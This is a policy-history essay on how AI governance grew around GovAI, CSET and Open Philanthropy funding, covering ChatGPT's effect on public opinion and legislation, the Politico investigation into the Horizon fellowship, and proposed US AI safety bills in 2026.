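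News coverage in 2020 focused on similar concerns. Stanford HAI reported on a search of 60,000 English-language news sources and more than 500,000 blogs, which found 3,047 articles on AI ethics. The biggest stories were the European Commission's white paper on AI, Google's dismissal of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, a new United Nations committee, the Vatican's plan for AI ethics and IBM's decision to stop selling facial recognition. The search used terms such as "fairness" and "privacy", so it would have missed some articles about extreme risk, although its terms also included "safety" and "human control".

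This work had its own funders. Governments were the largest, if we include the national strategies. In January 2017, the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and others put $27 million into the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, mainly to bring social scientists, lawyers and philosophers into the debate. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 to study how data and AI affect society. In 2019, Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million for an ethics institute.

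Some of this money reached GovAI, Dafoe's group, which also had grants from the Leverhulme Trust and the European Research Council. None of these funders was set up to prevent extreme risks from AI, so GovAI did not depend entirely on people who worried about those risks.

### Could anyone separate the two communities?

So far the comparison has assumed that people who worried about extreme risk and people who worried about present harms were two different groups. Many writers at the time made the same division, calling the two kinds of research "long-term" and "near-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that these labels mix up four separate choices:

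- *Capabilities*: whether to study today's AI or much more advanced systems.
- *Impacts*: whether to study immediate effects or effects far in the future.
- *Certainty*: whether to prefer well-understood problems or speculative ones.
- *Extremity*: whether to give priority to effects on a very large scale.

Each is a matter of degree, and a researcher can combine them in unexpected ways. For example, somebody might ask whether the biased software of 2020 could make society permanently more unequal, which is a question about the long-term effects of existing AI.

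Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone charted several groups by the first two choices, placing the AI Now Institute in New York in the corner for present systems and immediate effects. GovAI concentrated on long-term effects but studied AI at every level of ability, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge worked across much more of the chart. Prunkl and Whittlestone saw their own research as mostly about the longer-term effects of existing and near-future AI. They were well placed to notice the overlap, since Prunkl worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Whittlestone at the Leverhulme Centre.

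Prunkl and Whittlestone also thought the labels caused pointless arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that superintelligence was not a threat, because hardly any of them expected it soon. Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was about how important and useful it was to work on the problem now.

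In one passage relevant to takeoff, they wrote that a person who expects "very fast and/or discontinuous progress" over the next few years will find it more urgent to prepare for advanced AI, while a person who expects slow, gradual progress may think there is time to solve today's problems first. This links long-term governance work with belief in fast progress, whereas the takeoff explanation usually links it with belief in gradual progress. But the passage combines timelines ("over the next few years") with takeoff ("discontinuous"). They were also explaining why priorities might differ, and had not asked researchers what motivated them.

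The boundary between research on today's AI and research on advanced AI has remained blurred. A later literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, includes studies of today's AI if people in the field can learn from them, even when their authors were probably not thinking about advanced AI at all. We therefore can't subtract the people who had views about takeoff from Stanford HAI's figures. Because legislation and bias research grew fast, takeoff beliefs were probably unnecessary for most of the field. But we can't infer from that growth what motivated the few dozen people at GovAI, CSET and Open Philanthropy, some of whom were contributing to the same totals.

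### Did language models reach insiders first?

ChatGPT's predecessors were released early enough to influence interest in AI governance. Brundage gives the best evidence that GPT-2 changed how insiders behaved. In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which he co-wrote, urged AI researchers to think harder about whether publishing their work would help criminals. As far as he could tell, the report had no direct effect on what researchers published. A year later, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, and people in the field argued about publication for months.

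Some laboratories then changed their practices. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their language model GROVER in stages, giving researchers access before the public. Salesforce gave a long defense of its decision to publish a model called CTRL. OpenAI exchanged views with these groups and with Facebook, and began asking developers to warn one another before publishing similar systems. Brundage took part in the GPT-2 release, so he had a reason to see it as important, but the other laboratories' decisions are documented.

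Researchers concerned with bias were also paying attention to language models before the public was, and their objections to abusive output didn't depend on a theory of takeoff. Google dismissed Gebru in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. FAccT published the paper in 2021, and by March 2022 Stanford HAI was calling it a canonical work in AI ethics. DeepMind reported in December 2021 that larger versions of its model Gopher were more likely to continue a toxic prompt with toxic text, but also better at recognising toxicity.

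Whether language models also influenced Open Philanthropy's grants is harder to establish. The dates are as follows:

| Date | Language models | Open Philanthropy's grants |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | | CSET, $55 million |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 | |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes its paper on GPT-3 | GovAI, $450,000 |
| June 2020 | OpenAI offers GPT-3 to approved developers | |
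| January 2021 | | CSET, $8 million |
| August 2021 | | CSET, $38.92 million |
| 2021 | | GovAI, $2,537,600 |

The founding grant to CSET came before the public knew about GPT-2, and OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper only on 28 May 2020, probably too late to affect that month's grant to GovAI. But Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board and may well have heard about both models before OpenAI announced them, so publication dates are a poor guide to what this funder knew.

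Open Philanthropy's public explanations give little evidence of a connection between GPT-3 and its grants. It described the 2021 grant to GovAI as a continuation of its earlier support. *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* highlights 2020 grants to CSET, an AI safety centre at Berkeley, a new class of AI fellows, and research on adversarial robustness (making systems harder to fool with deliberately misleading inputs). Sudden concern about GPT-3 would more likely have led to grants for studying language models. Short public summaries can leave out private reasons, though, and people at the foundation were surely discussing a model as striking as GPT-3.

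The 2021 grants came late enough for GPT-3 to have affected their size. If it did, it was probably by making human-level AI look closer, since GPT-3 could write passable essays and computer code after training mainly to predict text. But Open Philanthropy also had more ordinary reasons to renew its support that year. CSET had shown that officials would read its work, and GovAI was leaving Oxford and needed money to set up on its own.

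## What changed after ChatGPT?

Two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Americans were hardly more worried about AI than they had been a year earlier. The share who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37 per cent in November 2021 and 38 per cent in mid-December 2022 (Pew Research Center, 2026). By the summer of 2023, it had risen to 52 per cent. It has changed little since and was 52 per cent again in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

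ChatGPT and the products that followed it probably caused much of this jump, but people who worried about extreme risk were also raising the alarm. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety organised a letter warning of a "risk of extinction from AI", which people at leading AI companies signed. Open Philanthropy had given the group $5.2 million a few months earlier (Bordelon, 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico). Some of the public's concern may therefore have come from the field, though it is hard to say how much.

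### Faster growth, or the old trend?

The table compares figures from around ChatGPT's release with later ones. The figures on hearings, bills and laws come mostly from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The staff estimates come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a LessWrong post.

| Measure | Earlier | 2023 | Latest |
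|---|---|---|---|
| Americans more concerned than excited about AI | 38% (December 2022) | 52% | 52% (2026) |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress | 18 (2022) | 131 | 102 (2025) |
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress | 130 (2021) | 171 | 221 (2024) |
| AI laws passed by US states | Fewer than 10 (2020) | 49 | 150 (2025) |
| AI laws passed in 116 countries and territories | More than 40 (2022) | 30 | 40 (2024) |
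| Full-time staff in non-technical AI safety | About 100 (2022) | Not stated | About 500 (2025) |

Congressional hearings show the clearest break from the earlier trend. Congress called 5 witnesses on AI in 2017 and 18 in 2022, an average increase of about 29 per cent a year. In 2023 it called 131, compared with the 23 expected at that rate.

The trend in bills is less clear. Members of Congress tend to introduce more bills in the first year of each two-year term, so it makes sense to compare 2021 with 2023, and 2022 with 2024. The number of AI bills introduced rose by about a third from 2021 to 2023, which looks like ordinary growth, but almost tripled from 2022 to 2024. Only four AI bills passed in 2024.

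The number of new AI laws worldwide did not jump after ChatGPT's release. It was higher in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month, than in either 2023 or 2024. American states did begin passing AI laws faster, but many of those laws deal with deepfakes, companion chatbots and discrimination, which have little to do with the problems GovAI was founded to study.

The staff estimates are the most relevant to the governance turn but the least reliable. If they are right, non-technical staff, who work on policy, governance and advocacy, grew fivefold in three years, while technical safety staff doubled from 300 to 600. Governance would then have grown from a quarter to 45 per cent of the field, and most of the governance turn would have happened after ChatGPT.

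The 2022 estimate of 100 people looks too low, since CSET alone had more than 50 staff in 2021, and the 2025 estimate of 500 includes more organisations. Together they imply growth of about 71 per cent a year, while the post's model of non-technical work since 2010 gives roughly 30 per cent, which would have turned 100 people into only 220 by 2025. The post's graphs do bend upwards around 2023, though a straight line also fits them well.

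*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* also assumes that every organisation always had its present number of staff, which makes the early years in its graphs look too large and hides some of the recent growth. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that dozens of organisations were still missing. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar also rose, from 45 to over 300, but some of them may have relabelled work they were already doing. The field probably did grow faster after 2022, but any estimate of how much faster is uncertain.

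Open Philanthropy's known grants do not show a similar jump. It gave CSET almost $47 million in 2021. Its two grants to RAND in spring 2023 were $5.5 million for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. These are far from all its grants, but they show that it was already spending heavily on policy before ChatGPT.

### Institutes, summits and laws

Governments also began setting up AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models. Britain and the United States announced the first ones in November 2023, around the time of the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, more governments promised to create their own. That month the British institute released free software for testing a model's knowledge, reasoning and ability to act on its own. By November 2024, nine countries and the European Union had formed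 a network of institutes.

Before ChatGPT, researchers at GovAI could write about how governments might check a company's models, but no government had an office to do it. The international AI summits held after ChatGPT lost their focus on safety fairly soon. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries supported. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a shift in such meetings towards investment, adoption and national control of AI.

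The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so ChatGPT did not cause the law, but it did change what the law covers. According to CSIS, the EU "scrambled to modify" the draft to include generative models after ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament passed the Act in March 2024, and its obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to test their most advanced models for safety before release, and would have let the state's attorney general sue over harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the new emphasis on transparency was partly a response to the fight over SB 1047. New York's legislature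 passed a related bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025.

AI safety also entered election campaigns. In October 2025 the California bill's main author, Scott Wiener, and his New York counterpart, Alex Bores, announced that they were running for Congress, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. The early governance centres had mostly tried to persuade officials and researchers, and had seldom needed support from voters.

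### Where the early staff went

Dafoe had left GovAI for DeepMind before ChatGPT came out. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had been informally advising DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and thought he could influence more decisions from inside the company. He had concluded from history that in a crisis, a lot depends on who is in the room and what ideas they bring.

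Allan Dafoe's team at DeepMind tests models for dangerous abilities, and this work led to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's approach to managing extreme risks from its most advanced models. Jade Leung, who worked closely with Dafoe at GovAI, went to OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the British AI safety institute, which does similar work for the government.

Some of this work has become law, at least in outline. CSIS sees a consensus forming that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 now requires something close to that. Because several companies and many researchers promoted such frameworks, tracing the law directly to GovAI's work is conjecture.

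Matheny had left CSET for the White House, and by the spring of 2023 he was chief executive of RAND. Open Philanthropy gave RAND two grants that spring for him to spend at his discretion. He recommended licensing advanced AI, both to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*. That September he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board.

Jeff Alstott had worked alongside Matheny in the White House and was also at RAND by 2023. On 19 April that year, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, he emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND later said this was because the proposal was not final.

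In September, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risk from AI, together with Dewey Murdick of CSET. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". His remark is good evidence that he was listening, but weaker evidence that the witnesses changed his mind, since he was describing a fear he apparently already had.

Remco Zwetsloot, who had written with Dafoe about AI risks in 2019, later co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology specialists working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy provided its first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy was already describing the kind of fellows it wanted in August 2022, three months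 before ChatGPT, so the program was not a reaction to ChatGPT. But congressional offices had much more use for the fellows once members of Congress were asking about AI.

### The Politico investigation

The investigation that Politico published in October 2023 centred on Horizon. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing scheme with Josh Hawley. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

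Critics worried about this money's effect on Congress's priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said attention to speculative dangers would distract legislators from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also expected licensing to protect the largest companies, since few others could afford to comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might make only one serious attempt at AI policy before losing interest.

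Others objected to the arrangement itself. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, called it a conflict of interest, because fellows might help write rules for companies with links to their funder. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

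Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the organisation, its funders or its grantees. He said the OpenAI payment was a grant for safety work, not an investment, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups that built less dangerous systems. Many experts disagreed with him, though Anthropic's Jack Clark had opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

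Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not pursue particular policies, direct fellows to particular offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term risk. This is slightly hard to reconcile with the August 2022 document, which said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

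The think tanks defended their independence. RAND said its rules prevented any funder from influencing its findings. CSET said it had complete discretion over its research and that some of its staff emphasised present harms. The Center for a New American Security, whose researcher Paul Scharre had come to support licensing, said it took no institutional positions. The senators' offices mostly said elected members and senior staff made the decisions, but Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the senator's licensing plan.

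In *Fortune*, Lazzaro (2023) called the influence covert. That is only partly fair, since Horizon listed its fellows and their previous jobs on its website, where Bordelon found some of them. Alstott's proposal was a better example of something the public was not meant to see. Bordelon's article was one of a series he wrote on AI safety groups and effective altruism, according to a LessWrong post, *Catalogue of Politico Reports and Other Cited Articles*.

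Some criticism came from effective altruists themselves. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, one commenter thought the strategy of working inside AI companies should be debated. The commenter cited the activist Holly Elmore, who had written that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they could lose influence by doing so. A funder that depends on access has a reason to avoid supporting protest even if nobody stands to make money.

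The investigation shows that Open Philanthropy's grantees had access to the people writing AI policy, but not that they changed a bill. Later events suggest their power was limited. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, including its reporting requirements for advanced models, and Congress had still passed no licensing law by December 2026. In May 2025, Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, which is the kind of present harm that critics feared it would neglect. Venkatasubramanian had feared that Congress would lose interest after one attempt, but it did not.

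### What would have been missing?

Much of the response would probably have happened without GovAI, CSET or Open Philanthropy. The European Commission had already drafted its AI Act, and state legislators opposed deepfakes for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Alarm about ChatGPT would have led to hearings anyway. Licensing would have come up too, because OpenAI and Sam Altman openly supported it in 2023.

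The early institutions' most likely contribution was people. Zwetsloot told Politico that in an ideal world government offices would have their own permanent experts and not need Horizon. Supporters and critics of the network agreed that Washington was short of technical staff. Dafoe had predicted in 2020 that most of the value of governance research would come from trained and trusted people, and Leung, Matheny and Alstott fit that prediction well. These are guesses, but without them the British institute might have taken longer to get going, and congressional staff might have had no detailed licensing plan from outside industry to read in April 2023.

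Without Open Philanthropy, others would have filled at least some of the jobs. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also pay for congressional fellows, and Venkatasubramanian compared Open Philanthropy's network to one that the former Google executive Eric Schmidt had built. Companies were also eager to advise. Industry's share of witnesses at AI hearings rose from 13 per cent in the Congress that began in 2017 to 37 per cent in the one that began in 2025, while academia's fell from 26 to 15 per cent. My best guess is that the policy response would have been similar in size, but companies would have had more say and extreme risks would have received less attention, though there is no way to establish this from documents.

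### The bills of 2026

In 2026, a newer model replaced ChatGPT as the cause of new interest in AI in Washington. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to that April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. Before then, the White House had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws.

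In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about existential risk, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar pledge and paused training of its most capable models. Executives signed a safety accord with Trump on 29 September. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal, the senators behind the 2023 licensing proposal, pressed for a vote on their AI bill. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills that month.

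Proposals in the House changed quickly. In June, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte offered a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, still aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

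*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing scheme by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Alstott had circulated a licensing plan three years earlier, but it is uncertain whether MONITOR drew on it, because Hashim and colleagues say the bill would mostly formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

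The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors outlined it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable for unintended harm their models do to other people. It would also let CAISI, the successor to the American safety institute created in 2023, limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of AI research.

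Of these measures, limits on the rate of progress come closest to a policy about takeoff, and they respond to the fear that takeoff will be fast. The people whose careers link the early institutions to later policy gave other reasons for what they did. Dafoe wanted to influence DeepMind's leaders, and Zwetsloot wanted to fill a shortage of experts. Moskovitz said he had invested in Anthropic because of the safety problems of transformative AI "coming to market", a reason closer to a belief about timelines.

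Hashim and colleagues see delay as the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to take effect. A takeoff that lasted days or months could begin and end before then.
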